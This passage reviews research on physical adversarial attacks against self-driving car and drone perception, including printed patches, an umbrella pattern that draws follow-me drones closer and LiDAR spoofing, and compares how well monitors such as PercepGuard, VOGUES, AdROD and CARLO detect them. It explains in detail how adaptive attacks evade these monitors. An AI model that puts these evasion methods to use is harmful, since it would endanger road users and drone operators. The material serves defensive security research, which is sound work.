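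In the same study's retest, PercepGuard detected 95.9% of the attacks, close to its developers' figure, but its false alarm rate was 23.3% instead of 5%. It flagged almost one correct label in four, so a vehicle could hardly act on its alarms. It often misclassified pedestrians and cyclists as vehicles, partly because attacks failed in some frames, so an object seemed to jump and its track looked too fast for a cyclist.

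Yu and colleagues also tested three adaptive attacks on PhySense. The first tried to disrupt the texture and behaviour steps, and 12.0% of its examples got past PhySense at least once. The second used the final outputs of the detector and PhySense as feedback, and 7.0% of its examples got past at least once. As a shortcut, PhySense reuses a label from earlier frames if it agreed with the detector there. The third attack tried to plant a false label that PhySense would carry forward, but it never succeeded.

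These percentages cannot be converted into detection rates. An example counts if it succeeds once, even if it fails on every other video, so the share of attempts that got through may be much smaller. However, the percentages also partly reflect how long the researchers searched, because parts of PhySense block the most efficient attack methods and they had to search by slower trial and error. They accept that an attacker with enough computing power and time could defeat most of the features.

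### Matching body parts to boxes

An attacker can also leave the label unchanged and move the box. If a car's box slides sideways, the car seems to change lanes, and the vehicle behind may accelerate into it. The label is correct and lane changes are ordinary. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) tested PercepGuard and two other defences against false movements of this kind, and none of the three detected any.

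VOGUES, which shares several developers with PercepGuard, looks for the parts that an object should have:

1. It cuts each object out of the image.
2. A pose estimation network, which locates joints and similar landmarks, marks the visible parts. For a person these include the head and limbs, and for a vehicle the wheels, bumpers and licence plate.
3. It draws a box around the parts and measures how well this box matches each tracked one: overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside either box.
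4. It tries to pair every tracked box with exactly one set of parts, at an overlap of at least 0.5, and raises an alarm if anything is left over.
5. A second network checks whether the parts move realistically from frame to frame.

Moving a pedestrian's box away leaves two clues, a box with no person in it and a pedestrian with no box. Projecting a picture of a person into the false box removes only the first. The overlap limit still allows some displacement, since two boxes of equal size can be offset sideways by a third of their width and still have an overlap (intersection over union) of 0.5.

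Muller and colleagues report an average detection rate of 96.78%, with 99.49% for attacks added digitally to images and 94.06% for physical ones. They give an overall false alarm rate of 3.29%, which is higher than their rates for both driving (1.78%) and video surveillance (2.98%). A combined rate cannot be higher than both of its parts, and pooling the two sets of samples gives about 2.3%.

An adaptive attacker has to falsify the parts as well as the box. In digital tests with no limit on the strength of the pattern, attackers could always do this, but they needed changes about 50% stronger than before. Without the second network, the increase was about 22%. The researchers then confined the pattern to surfaces a real projector could reach but still allowed unlimited brightness. VOGUES detected only 10% of these attacks, another 5% failed for other reasons, and the rest succeeded. With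 a real projector, VOGUES detected every adaptive attack that had fooled the tracker, mainly because the projector's light was too weak to suppress all the body parts.

### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, studied drones that follow a chosen person, a feature used by hobbyists, police forces and sometimes stalkers. The operator marks the person in one frame, and a tracker finds the same person in later frames. Many of these drones have no separate measurement of distance. They rely on the geometry of the camera:

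distance = focal length × person's real height / person's height in the image

The drone holds its distance from the person by keeping the person's box at a constant size. If the box shrinks to half its height, the drone responds as if the person were twice as far away and flies forward until the box returns to its original size.

Researchers printed a pattern on an umbrella that made a drone's tracker put a small box on the umbrella instead of a full-sized box on the person. The drone then came closer, so someone on the ground could catch it in a net or knock it out of the air. That person might be a suspect avoiding the police or someone protecting themselves from a stalker.

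Three commercial drones each made ten test flights. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 m away came within 9 m, the range of a net gun, in 60% of flights. A DJI Neo and a HoverAir, which follow people from about 2 m, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights.

A general-purpose symbolic monitor has little to flag here. The label "person" is correct, because someone is holding the umbrella. The box shrinks gradually, as it would if that person walked away. Only the distance, which the drone calculates from the box, is false.

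### The retest

Xie and colleagues then tested whether existing monitors would notice. They compared a simple version of the attack with one designed to keep the properties that each monitor tests consistent. The table gives the average alarm rates over four trackers:

| Monitor | Normal tracking | Ordinary umbrella | Simple attack | Consistent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | Not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
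| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

The consistent attack against PercepGuard gave the false box the proportions of a standing person. The alarm rate fell to 2.8%, below the false alarm rate that Man and colleagues had reported for ordinary driving. PercepGuard was working as designed, since its network checks whether a sequence of boxes suits a pedestrian and the attack produced boxes that did.

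To evade VOGUES, the pattern also had to produce false body parts in the pose the person held just before opening the umbrella. This worked less reliably, with an alarm rate of 32% to 78% depending on the tracker. Ordinary umbrellas also hide body parts and set off more alarms on average than the attack, so an operator cannot tell from an alarm whether an umbrella is an attack. Loosening the check enough to prevent these false alarms would probably let more attacks through. The check is still somewhat useful where umbrellas are rare, since it flagged about half of the attacks and under 4% of normal tracking.

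Xie and colleagues also tested *VisionGuard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a monitor that examines the drone's own movement. It was designed to protect the visual perception of self-driving cars, and its code release (2024) records tests on nine attacks. Xie and colleagues describe it as predicting the vehicle's next movements from its recent ones and raising an alarm when the actual movements differ too much from the prediction. An attack that works in some frames and fails in others should make the vehicle move erratically. The umbrella attack did not, because this type of tracker produces smooth results from frame to frame. The attack raised no alarm at any threshold they tried, including some at which normal tracking did. The test covered only one simulated attack and one normal flight, each about 13 seconds long.

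Xie and colleagues discuss PhySense but do not test it. They group it with VOGUES as a defence that uses visual features beyond the box, and argue that the same approach would defeat PhySense. That is plausible for its size check, which depends on a single camera, because a small object nearby can look the same in one image as a large object far away. The texture check might be harder to pass, because the samples would come from printed fabric instead of a person's clothes.

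No one has yet shown a printed umbrella that evades these monitors on a flying drone. The PercepGuard and VOGUES results come from recorded videos with the pattern added digitally, and the researchers knew the trackers in detail. They used a simpler pattern for the commercial drones, which they had not designed to evade any monitor.

### Why the results differ

The retest used a different task from the developers' tests of PercepGuard. In the original tests, a car was labeled as a person, and its speed and shape contradicted the label. In the drone test, the label was correct but the distance was wrong, an error PercepGuard was never meant to detect. Even the simple attack evaded PercepGuard about 40% of the time.

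The attackers also controlled different amounts of the object's surface. A screen on a truck leaves the truck's edges in view, which helps keep the detector's box in place. When Man and colleagues let the attacker alter nearly the whole scene, detection without speed fell to 42.4%. An umbrella gives an attacker similar control for much less money, because it covers most of the person and leaves little in view that conflicts with the pattern. Crouching so that the umbrella hid the whole body seemed to make the attack work more often. In VOGUES's video-surveillance tests, by contrast, the attackers projected light into the scene, and the person's body remained visible to the camera.

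Finally, the retest changed the defences. Xie and colleagues used the published version of PercepGuard, which takes boxes but not speed as input. Muller and colleagues had not released the second network of VOGUES, so the retest used a replacement trained on videos of human actions. VOGUES normally pairs every box in the scene with a set of parts. The drone's tracker follows one person and ignores everyone else, so Xie and colleagues compared its box only with the detected object that overlapped it most. The rebuilt version therefore could not look for a body without a box, one of the clues VOGUES was built to find, so the retest may understate the original's performance. The rebuilt version behaved much like the original on normal footage, with a false alarm rate of 3.7%.

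Adding speed to PercepGuard would probably not have changed the outcome much. On a motorway, speed shows that the supposed person is moving at 60 mph, but here it would show a person moving away from the drone about as fast as the drone flies forward. In one test the DJI Mini flew forward at 5 m/s, a running pace. An attacker could keep the apparent speed down to a walk by shrinking the box more slowly, so a speed check would delay the drone's approach without exposing the cause.

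### Whether more checks make an attack more expensive

None of the three defences is presented as unbeatable. Their developers argue that each extra property checked makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to falsify all the properties at once and keep them consistent over time.

For projected light, this argument is even stronger than they make it. Man and colleagues estimate that

projector brightness needed ∝ strength of the pattern × surrounding light × distance²

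At night and from 2 m away, their $180 projector produced about a tenth of the strength needed to evade PercepGuard. They estimate that reaching the needed strength from 3 m would cost about $13,000. For daylight they suggest a used 75,000-lumen projector costing $375,000, a figure Muller and colleagues repeat. But the daylight in their example is over 1,300 times brighter than the night-time light, so by their formula the attacker would need about 12 million lumens, which makes a projector attack in full daylight close to impossible.

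An umbrella avoids this expense because sunlight illuminates the printed pattern, which Xie and colleagues ordered from an online printing service. Giving the pattern extra properties to pass the monitors made it harder to compute but required no additional equipment, and the attack lost little strength. The researchers scored each pattern by how often it produced a sufficiently small and confident false box, averaged over a range of thresholds. Across the four trackers, the mean score was 53.6% for patterns that ignored the monitors, 57.3% for patterns designed to pass PercepGuard and 48.0% for patterns designed to pass VOGUES.

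Muller and colleagues also expect strong patterns to attract attention and cite a study in which nearly 98% of people noticed changes of the size needed. A passer-by who noticed might call the police, or a passenger might take over the car. But people may notice a pattern without suspecting it. In a survey of 200 Americans by Xie and colleagues, only 5.9% found the printed umbrella suspicious.

In a mathematical version of the argument, Muller and colleagues conclude that VOGUES meets a condition, derived by Gürel and colleagues, under which extra models are certain to improve on a main network. But VOGUES adds only one model of each kind, which is too few, as it was in the sticker experiment. With so few, the condition fails whenever the detector and tracker are right more than about 40% of the time, as they are in any usable system. VOGUES may still improve on the tracker alone, but the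 theorem does not guarantee it.

The defenders' argument is stronger on two other points. First, each of the consistent umbrella patterns targeted only one monitor, and the retest did not include a pattern that had to pass both PercepGuard and VOGUES, or PhySense's checks on four kinds of evidence. Second, the attack depended on knowing the tracker, since patterns made for one tracker seldom worked on another, and only one of the printed umbrellas fooled the commercial drones. Xie and colleagues reply that an attacker can buy the same drone and reverse-engineer it, which takes skill and time but only has to be done once per drone model.

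How much harder a new check makes an attack depends mostly on where the check gets its data. Checks on box shape, body parts and texture all use the same camera image, so an attacker who controls the surface in that image can design one pattern to satisfy several of them. The pattern cannot affect a car's speed sensor, so to falsify that reading the attacker needs a second device, close to the car and synchronised with the pattern.

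### What an independent distance measurement would add

For the drone, the most useful independent evidence is the true distance to the person. Suppose a drone follows someone from 12 m away, and the umbrella halves the height of the box. The drone responds as if the distance were 24 m, but a laser rangefinder or radar would still measure about 12 m. A monitor could apply the rule

alarm if (distance calculated from the box − measured distance) > margin

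The margin limits how close an attacker can draw the drone. The drone flies forward only while the calculated distance is above 12 m. With a margin of 2 m, the monitor raises an alarm if the measured distance falls below 10 m during the approach, however slowly the attacker shrinks the box. The pattern cannot change the measurement, because the umbrella is about as far away as the person holding it.

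Man and colleagues found that falsifying the LiDAR made little difference, but in their tests the LiDAR supplied relative speed, which the network could mostly infer from changes in the size of the box. On the drone, the attacker falsifies the size of the box itself.

The rule would also raise an alarm when someone crouches or opens an ordinary umbrella, since the visible part of the person shrinks while the distance stays the same. In those cases, too, the box no longer indicates distance reliably, and the drone should stop approaching. A simpler design would use the measured distance to control the drone directly, or enforce a fixed minimum distance. Either would prevent most of the harm even if no monitor detected the attack.

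Manufacturers favour camera-only tracking because it is cheap and easy to fit to a drone. Xie and colleagues' drone carried a depth-sensing camera, but their test of the approach used only the size of the box. Depth readings from a pair of cameras would be less independent than those from a laser or radar, because projected light can falsify them from up to about 6 m away. A drone that stays at least 10 m away would be out of that attack's range.

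A single distance reading would not have caught the two pictures of people that PercepGuard missed at 2 mph, because the screen was where the camera placed the person. Man and colleagues suggest checking camera detections against LiDAR distances, mainly to find objects that an attack has hidden, though they did not test this. A LiDAR that measures many points would also help catch such pictures, because it would measure a surface as wide as a pickup truck where the camera detected a person.

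## A patch that makes an object disappear

A patch can lower a detector's confidence in an object so much that the detector doesn't report it. If the object is a pedestrian, the detector may then report an empty road, which is plausible, and rules about pedestrians don't apply because none was reported. Man and colleagues state that PercepGuard cannot handle this kind of attack. To detect the omission, a monitor needs evidence from earlier reports, the image itself or another sensor.

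### Two missing pedestrians

Suppose a car is driving at 40 km/h with a camera that takes 20 frames per second. The detector finds a pedestrian 30 m ahead and tracks her for a second. Then a patch on her coat takes effect and her box vanishes. A persistence rule can flag this:

if a tracked object's predicted position is in view and unobstructed, a box of the same class must appear near that position within the next few frames

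If the rule allows three frames, the alarm comes after 0.15 seconds, when the car has travelled another 1.7 m. Unlike the confidence rule of Balakrishnan and colleagues, this rule applies to the frames that follow an earlier detection, so a permanent disappearance violates it. It needs exceptions for people who leave the picture or step behind a van, and an attacker can try to make a disappearance look like one of those cases.

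A second pedestrian wears a patch that keeps the detector from ever reporting her, even when she first comes into range, so there is no track to continue. The reports are consistent from frame to frame, and no rule about earlier reports can distinguish this road from an empty one.

Which case occurs depends on the distance at which the patch works. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an outdoor test in which a patch on a stop sign had no effect on an undefended detector between 20 and 12 m, then fooled it in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 m and in every frame between 8 and 4 m. A car approaching that sign would already have a track of it when the attack began. The sign-hiding stickers that Wang and colleagues tested instead worked best from far away. A monitor could flag the sign's sudden appearance in the middle of the picture, but at 40 km/h a car covers the last 10 m in 0.9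 seconds.

### A stronger detector that starts when a track breaks

A persistence alarm does not tell the planner whether the object is still there. AdROD, the system of Wu and colleagues, responds to a broken track by searching for the object with a stronger set of detectors:

1. An ordinary detector processes each frame. A Kalman filter, a standard method for predicting motion from past measurements, tracks each object.
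2. If an object vanishes without first shrinking, as receding or gradually hidden objects usually do, the software puts it on a watch list and keeps predicting its position.
3. If the detector does not find the object again within three frames, the software starts an ensemble of up to ten other detectors.
4. These run one after another until they have found every object on the watch list, and the software puts the objects back into the report. If the search keeps failing, the software issues a warning and switches the ensemble off.

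A HyperNetwork, a neural network that produces weights for another network, generates the ensemble's detectors from fresh random numbers. Each detector also receives the image with its pixels shuffled differently within small blocks. An attacker may know the whole design but not the random numbers, so a single patch has to work on detectors that do not exist yet.

AdROD also has an always-on mode, which runs all ten detectors on every frame. The table shows how often printed patches on stop signs succeeded. A patch succeeds in a frame if the detector misses the sign, mislabels it or places its bounding box badly.

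| Test | No defence | Always on | On demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private road, average over distances | Up to 100%, depending on distance | 2.5% | 5.8% |
| Third-party vehicle, high-resolution patch | 75.9% | 31.0% | 34.5% |
| Third-party vehicle, low-resolution patch | 71.9% | 21.9% | 34.4% |

The third-party results are much weaker, though a car can stop for a sign without detecting it in every frame. In simulated driving, neither mode missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, the on-demand mode occasionally missed one because the sign was in view for too few frames to establish a track.

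The always-on mode is safer at that speed but slow. On a computer built for vehicles and robots, it processed 5.4 frames per second, compared with 68.7 for the on-demand mode without an attack and 13.9 during one. Wu and colleagues do not report how often the ensemble starts without an attack. When they allowed only one missed frame instead of three, almost every momentary miss started the ensemble.

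They tested adaptive attacks only on the always-on mode. An attacker who knew how the detectors were generated raised the success rate from 19.5% to at most 25.7%, and trying to make the detectors agree did not help. In the on-demand mode, an attacker could target the trigger instead. Step 2 exempts objects that shrink before they vanish, and Xie and colleagues' umbrella smoothly shrank a person's bounding box. A patch that did the same and then removed the box might never start the ensemble.

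The second pedestrian would not start it either. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an object must have been detected at least once, and suggest running the ensemble periodically as a fallback. With one check per second, a car at 40 km/h would travel 11 m between checks.

### Traces of an object in the same image

A detector may still hold some evidence of an object it fails to report. It proposes many candidate boxes and discards those with low scores, and a patch often lowers an object's score without erasing it. In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2023) look for discarded boxes that still score above a low threshold, 0.05 for one family of detectors, and paste a small picture, for example of a zebra, beside each one. They trained these pictures so that the detector finds them in a normal image but misses them near an adversarial patch, and the method raises an alarm when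 a picture is missed.

The method needs no track and takes about 0.1 seconds per image. It can vary the picture and its position at random, and in tests on 688 images, adaptive attackers could not bypass the defence completely. But if no discarded box reaches the threshold, the method treats the image as clean.

A second network can also examine the image. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. Two results match if they have the same label and their boxes overlap enough. The consistency score for an image is the harmonic mean of the shares of each model's results that have a match, which simplifies to

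C = 2 × number of matches / (objects from the detector + objects from the segmentation model)

A low score raises an alarm. Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on driving images with digital noise spread over the whole picture. They measured AUC, the probability that an attacked image scores lower than a clean one. Every pair had an AUC above 85%, and the best reached 99.9%. They report a detection rate of 99.9% for one of the best pairs, but no false alarm rate at the same threshold.

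They also tested an adaptive attack that tried to fool both models and keep their outputs consistent. It ruined the accuracy of both, but their score still fell from 0.91 on clean images to 0.52, and the AUC was 95%.

These results may not apply to a single missing pedestrian. If the segmentation model finds ten objects and the detector finds nine of them, the score is 2 × 9 / 19 = 0.95, higher than the 0.91 for clean images in the adaptive test. The noise attacks were easier to detect because they changed many objects at once and often added false ones. To detect removals, the monitor should raise an alarm whenever one model finds a pedestrian that the other misses, although ordinary disagreements would then cause more false alarms.

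The choice of models may need to change as well. Chen and colleagues recommend pairs with similar architectures, because an attack on one then disrupts the other in a different way. But if the pedestrian disappears from both outputs, the outputs match and the formula does not count her. Removal attacks therefore call for models that a single patch is unlikely to fool together. In a road test with a printed stop sign, a patch designed to fool only the detector hid the sign from it at 25 and 20 m, but the segmentation model still found the sign and the monitor logged an alarm.

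### Overlapping cameras and successive frames

*AD²* uses three cameras with overlapping views. A small network summarises each image, and two modules compare the summaries, one across the cameras and the other across two successive moments. In a driving simulator, the system classified all 4,450 test cases correctly, with no false alarms among the 1,780 clean ones. Statistically, the real false alarm rate could still be about 0.17%, which at 20 frames per second would mean an alarm about every 30 seconds.

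The attacks were blur caused by sound waves, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and digital noise that creates ghost objects. None was a removal patch. The system had trained on the same three types, and the test did not include an attacker who knew about the system.

A patch on a coat would probably pass a consistency check, because it is a real object in the scene. Every camera records it in the right place, and it stays there from frame to frame. The error arises only when the detector interprets the images.

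A monitor could instead compare the detector's results for each camera and flag a pedestrian who is detected in one view but not another. This helps only if the patch fails from one of the cameras' angles. For two cameras a metre apart, the angle to a pedestrian 20 m ahead differs by about 3 degrees, and attackers already design patches to work over a range of views.

### Certified defences

*DetectorGuard* (2021) was the first certified defence against patches that hide objects, and Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, improved on its results.

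ObjectSeeker draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out first one side and then the other, and runs an ordinary detector on each of the 120 resulting pictures. If a line separates the patch from enough of the pedestrian, one picture shows her without the patch, and the attacker cannot influence what the detector finds there. The software discards any box from these pictures that lies mostly inside a box from the full image, and adds the rest to the full image's detections.

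To certify an object, a separate program tries every position for a patch of a given size. For each one, it looks for a patch-free picture with a box that satisfies

(0.6 × area of the box − area of the box outside the object) / area of the object > T

The 0.6 is the threshold for discarding duplicates. The condition ensures that even if an attacker's false box displaces the good one, the remaining box still covers more than a fraction T of the object. Xiang and colleagues set T to zero in their main tests, so the guarantee in those tests is that the report will contain a correctly labeled box that covers some part of the object, possibly a small one.

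The table gives the share of objects certified against one square patch covering 1% of the image. VOC and COCO are standard collections of everyday photographs.

| Position of the patch | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| Close to the object | 46.7% | 28.8% |
| On the object | 18.0% | 15.5% |

The last row matters most for a patch on a coat. In a small test on VOC, the researchers split the patch into two halves that the attacker could place separately, and the certified share for patches on the object fell to 5.1%.

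ObjectSeeker lowers accuracy only slightly. Average precision, a standard measure that combines missed and false detections, fell from 94.3% to 92.9% on VOC and from 70.3% to 69.3% on COCO. But it is much slower than the plain detector. Wu and colleagues measured 97 times the running time, though Xiang and colleagues reached 25 frames per second with eight graphics processors and other optimisations. In Wu and colleagues' tests, ObjectSeeker reduced the success rate of a rectangular patch on pedestrians from 68.5% to 52.4%, but did not protect against patches on cars.

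A large printed surface can exceed the certified size, because the limit is a share of the image and a patch takes up more of the image as the car approaches. The camera in the third-party test of AdROD had a field of view of 74.5° by 54°. At 10 m, 1% of its image covers a square about 1.2 m across, a larger area than a pedestrian. The back of a truck, 2.5 m wide and high, exceeds 1% at 20 m and fills about 16% of the image at 5 m. Researchers can certify against larger patches, but they can then certify fewer objects, and if the pattern covers the whole object, there is nothing left to detect. Xiang and colleagues note that it is impossible to certify against an attack of unknown size.

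A car also cannot check whether the guarantee applies to the pedestrian in front of it, because the certification program needs the locations of the real objects. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a version of this problem for image classification, where the system only has to name the main object in a picture. Its method can issue a certificate for an image that may already contain a patch.

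For a patch covering about 2% of the image, it classified 81.3% of clean test images correctly. For 15.6% of the test images, it could guarantee a correct label and a valid certificate even after an attacker added the patch. PatchCURE, an earlier method, certified 53.4% at nearly the same accuracy, but it cannot issue certificates for images in which a patch has already changed the label. Neither PatchCURE nor another earlier method could certify any image against two patches that each covered about 5% of the image.

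Certification with MRCert took 34 hours for a standard set of 50,000 images on one graphics processor. That is about 2.4 seconds per image, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 27 m.

A guaranteed warning is easier to provide than a guaranteed correct answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certified accuracy of 70.1% and 73.6% with two networks, also for a 2% patch. A car would still have good reason to slow down after a warning that did not include the pedestrian's location.

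### Objects that both camera and LiDAR miss

LiDAR can check for the second pedestrian more directly. A printed pattern changes the colours of her coat but hardly affects its shape, so the laser still measures a solid object where the report shows empty road. Buerkle and colleagues' occupancy grid would flag the occupied cells without needing a track, provided the attacker cannot also falsify the LiDAR signal.

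Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that a single object can defeat both camera and LiDAR detectors. They used optimisation to alter the shape of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, leaving them looking slightly worn or broken. The new shape changed both the camera image and the positions of the LiDAR points. The attack succeeded more than 91% of the time across three types of object and the fusion systems of two open-source driving platforms. The researchers assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the fusion system, but objects designed for one system still worked on another about 75% of the time.

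A 3D-printed version evaded LiDAR detection in 107 of 108 frames recorded from a car. In a miniature set-up, it evaded both sensors at 85–90% of the positions tested. In a simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

This defeats any monitor that compares the two detectors' lists of objects, because both lists lack the cone. Hallyburton and Pajic's more recent proposal compares a graph of the scene from each sensor, and it would fail in the same way if neither graph contained the cone.

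The raw LiDAR data might still reveal the cone. The cone still reflected the laser, and the attack worked by moving the points so that a neural network did not detect an obstacle. An occupancy grid can mark cells as occupied without identifying what is in them, so it would probably mark the cone's cells. However, Cao and colleagues did not attack such a grid, and a low object might be mistaken for part of the road surface. The grid would also flag harmless things that reflect a laser, such as a drifting plastic bag, so a car that braked for every occupied cell that matched no detected object would brake too often.

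The attacker must also choose the object's shape. That is practical for a cone or a piece of debris, but a pedestrian would have to wear or carry something bulky enough to change her outline.

A separate emergency braking system based on radar or ultrasound could still prevent a collision. Cao and colleagues warn against relying on it, citing a study in which the systems in popular cars failed to avoid a crash 60% of the time. Even a successful emergency stop can lead to a rear-end collision.

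## A LiDAR object moved along the camera's line of sight

Printed patterns hardly affect LiDAR, but an attacker can spoof it with a laser. If a nearby device fires a laser at the sensor at the right moment, the sensor records a point where there is no surface. A cluster of these points can make a detector report an object.

Early defences relied on solid objects blocking what lies behind them, casting a shadow in the point cloud and moving continuously. These defences worked fairly well against fake objects in open space but do much worse when the attacker places the false points in line with a real car.

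### Blocking, shadows and continuity

A spoofed car can be detected with far fewer LiDAR points than a real car at the same distance returns. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) reports that a real car 5 to 8 m ahead returns about 2,000 points, while the best spoofing equipment of the time could inject about 200. But distant and partly hidden cars also return few points, and detectors learn to recognise them. The researchers took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 distant ones and moved them to a spot 5 to 8 m ahead. All three detectors they tested reported a car there every time, even though no object was blocking the view to explain the missing points.

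Their monitor, CARLO, looks for that explanation. It calculates two ratios for each reported car:

free-space ratio = cells inside the box that a laser beam passed through / all cells inside the box

penetration ratio = points behind the box / all points in the direction of the box

A real car stops most of the beams that reach it, so its penetration and free-space ratios are both low, whereas a sparse fake lets most beams through. The penetration ratio takes about 5 ms per car to calculate and the free-space ratio about 100 ms, so CARLO calculates the slower one only in doubtful cases. It detected about 95% of the fake cars, and at least 99.5% of its alarms were correct. The second figure is precision, which depends on how many fakes the test contains, so it does not give the false alarm rate.

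Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, used the empty region behind an object instead. A LiDAR mounted above the object gets no echoes from the ground for a distance of

shadow length = distance to the object × object's height / (LiDAR's height − object's height)

For a LiDAR 2 m above the road, a child 1.2 m tall standing 8 m away casts a shadow 12 m long. Shadow-Catcher scores the stray points inside the expected shadow, giving more weight to those near the object or along the shadow's centre line. It raises an alarm if the score is too high. It detected 94% of fake cars, pedestrians and cyclists, with a false alarm rate of 6.9%. The test used the correct boxes from the dataset's labels, but a vehicle would have only the boxes its detector predicts.

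The check works up to about 10 m. Each false point replaces a real one, and at close range the ground returns so many points that replacing 200 of them leaves the shadow visibly incomplete. Farther away, the attacker can clear the whole shadow region of points. Hau and colleagues accept that no defence would be viable against an attacker who could match the LiDAR's point density.

Shadows can also reveal real objects that a detector has missed. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) searches the point cloud for empty regions and traces each one back to the obstacle that caused it. This method might detect the altered traffic cone of Cao and colleagues, though a small cone casts a short shadow.

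Two other monitors test continuity. 3D-TC2, which You, Hau and Demetriou (2021) describe in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, uses earlier frames to predict which class of object will occupy each patch of ground. It raises an alarm if the detector reports a car where the prediction is mostly background. ADoPT, by Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), uses the LiDAR points instead of the detector's boxes. It shifts the points from ten earlier frames to where they should be now, overlays the new frame and looks for clusters that contain only new points.

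Cho and colleagues also retested CARLO and 3D-TC2. They used nuScenes, a driving dataset on which 3D-TC2's developers had tested it too, but CARLO's had not:

| Check | Test | Fakes detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | Developers' | About 95% of cars | Not reported |
| CARLO | Retest | 48–54% | 47–48% |
| Shadow-Catcher | Developers' | 94% | 6.9% |
| 3D-TC2 | Developers' | 98% of cars, 47–57% of pedestrians | Not reported |
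| 3D-TC2 | Retest | 54–99% of cars, 48–57% of pedestrians | 16–21% |
| ADoPT | Developers' | 85–98% | 4.5–9.3% |

CARLO probably did poorly in the retest for several reasons. The retest counted a frame as a false alarm if CARLO flagged any object in it, so a busy street gave CARLO many chances to raise one. The LiDAR also had 32 laser beams instead of 64, and CARLO needs boxes that fit their objects closely.

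Even ADoPT's false-alarm rate would be a burden in traffic. At ten frames per second, false alarms in 4.5% of frames mean about one every two seconds, if the errors are independent. ADoPT also took 2.1 seconds to process a frame, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 29 m.

The tests of 3D-TC2 and ADoPT used fakes that appeared in a single frame. An attacker who can keep a fake in place for a second gives it a history, which leaves the continuity checks fewer inconsistencies to detect. ADoPT also missed fakes that touched a real object, because it grouped their points with the real ones. Cho and colleagues consider those misses fairly harmless because the vehicle would avoid the real object anyway, but this is true only if the fake doesn't change where the real object seems to be.

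### The frustum attack

A camera measures direction well but distance poorly. The outline of a car in an image defines a pyramid-shaped region, called a frustum, that starts at the camera and widens with distance. With only a single image, the car could be anywhere along the frustum. LiDAR normally supplies the missing distance.

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows how a frustum attack can exploit this division of labour. The attacker places false LiDAR points in front of or behind a real car, inside its frustum. The camera detects a car in that direction, so it appears to confirm the false object. The attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is, but does not need to know anything about the perception software or tamper with the camera.

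The researchers first placed fakes without regard to the camera image. Three of the four fusion algorithms generally accepted fewer than 5% of them, so adding a camera is a good defence against a careless attacker. The fourth, EPNET, accepted more, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

They then tested the frustum attack on eight perception algorithms. They simulated over 75 million attacks on recorded drives against seven of them, three that use only LiDAR and four that fuse it with a camera. For nearly every car between 15 and 40 m away, at least one combination of distance and number of points produced a false object. An attacker on the road would not know the best combination, so a single attempt would succeed less often. But the attack needed few points, with the smallest number that worked averaging below 20 for nearly all the algorithms, and a random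 cluster worked about as well as a copy of a real car's outline.

The attack can also remove the real car from the system's output. Some fusion systems allow only one object per frustum, so a false object replaces the true one and the car seems to have moved. In one example, a car 25 m away returned 238 points. Adding 20 random points 7 m behind it made the system report the car at the false position.

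In a simulator test, the eighth system, Baidu's Apollo, detected a false object in front of the real car and made an emergency stop in the middle of the lane.

With the CARLO defence in place, 92% to 100% of successful attacks still succeeded, depending on the algorithm. Against a redesigned detector by Sun and colleagues, which judges points from the LiDAR's own viewpoint, 90% succeeded. CARLO fails because the real car already blocks most beams to the space behind it. Few beams therefore pass through the false box, just as if it were solid, and the ground behind the box is already in shadow.

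The result for Shadow-Catcher is harder to interpret. Hallyburton and colleagues had to rebuild it without the original code, and they used boxes from a detector instead of correct ones. Across the four fusion algorithms, the rebuilt version missed 58% to 91% of the attacks and also rejected 64% to 97% of the real objects. A monitor that rejects most real objects is unusable even when nobody is attacking, so the test shows more about Shadow-Catcher's sensitivity to imprecise boxes than about using shadows to detect attacks.

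The defence tests also covered only false points 5 to 16 m behind the target. In the Apollo test, the false object was in front of the real car, so the car's points were behind the false box. CARLO counts points behind a box, so it might well flag that version.

A raw occupancy check could also help against the version of the attack that places false points behind the car. In the example above, the 238 real points were still in the data while the report placed the car 7 m farther on. The grid of Buerkle and colleagues would mark occupied cells at 25 m that belong to no reported object and raise an alarm. Hallyburton and colleagues did not test this. To evade the check, an attacker would have to replace the real points as well as add false ones. Hau and colleagues counted an average of 208 points from a car 20 to 25 m away and 117 from one 25 to 30 m away, so 200 false points could be enough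 to replace the real ones beyond about 25 m. But the attacker would have to control every beam that hits the car.

### Moving the false object over time

A single false frame rarely changes how a car drives, because the tracker models objects as moving smoothly. Hallyburton and colleagues therefore ran sequences of attacks against a Kalman filter with a standard plausibility check, which ignores measurements too far from the predicted position.

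In one sequence, a car stood 35 m away at a junction. The attacker injected ten clusters of points over two seconds, placed so that the car seemed to accelerate towards the victim. The detector and tracker accepted eight of them, and the resulting track predicted a collision about one second later. In another sequence, the victim was following a car on a motorway and already had a precise track of it. Five false clusters in one second made the car ahead seem to pull away, which would lead adaptive cruise control to speed up and close the real gap.

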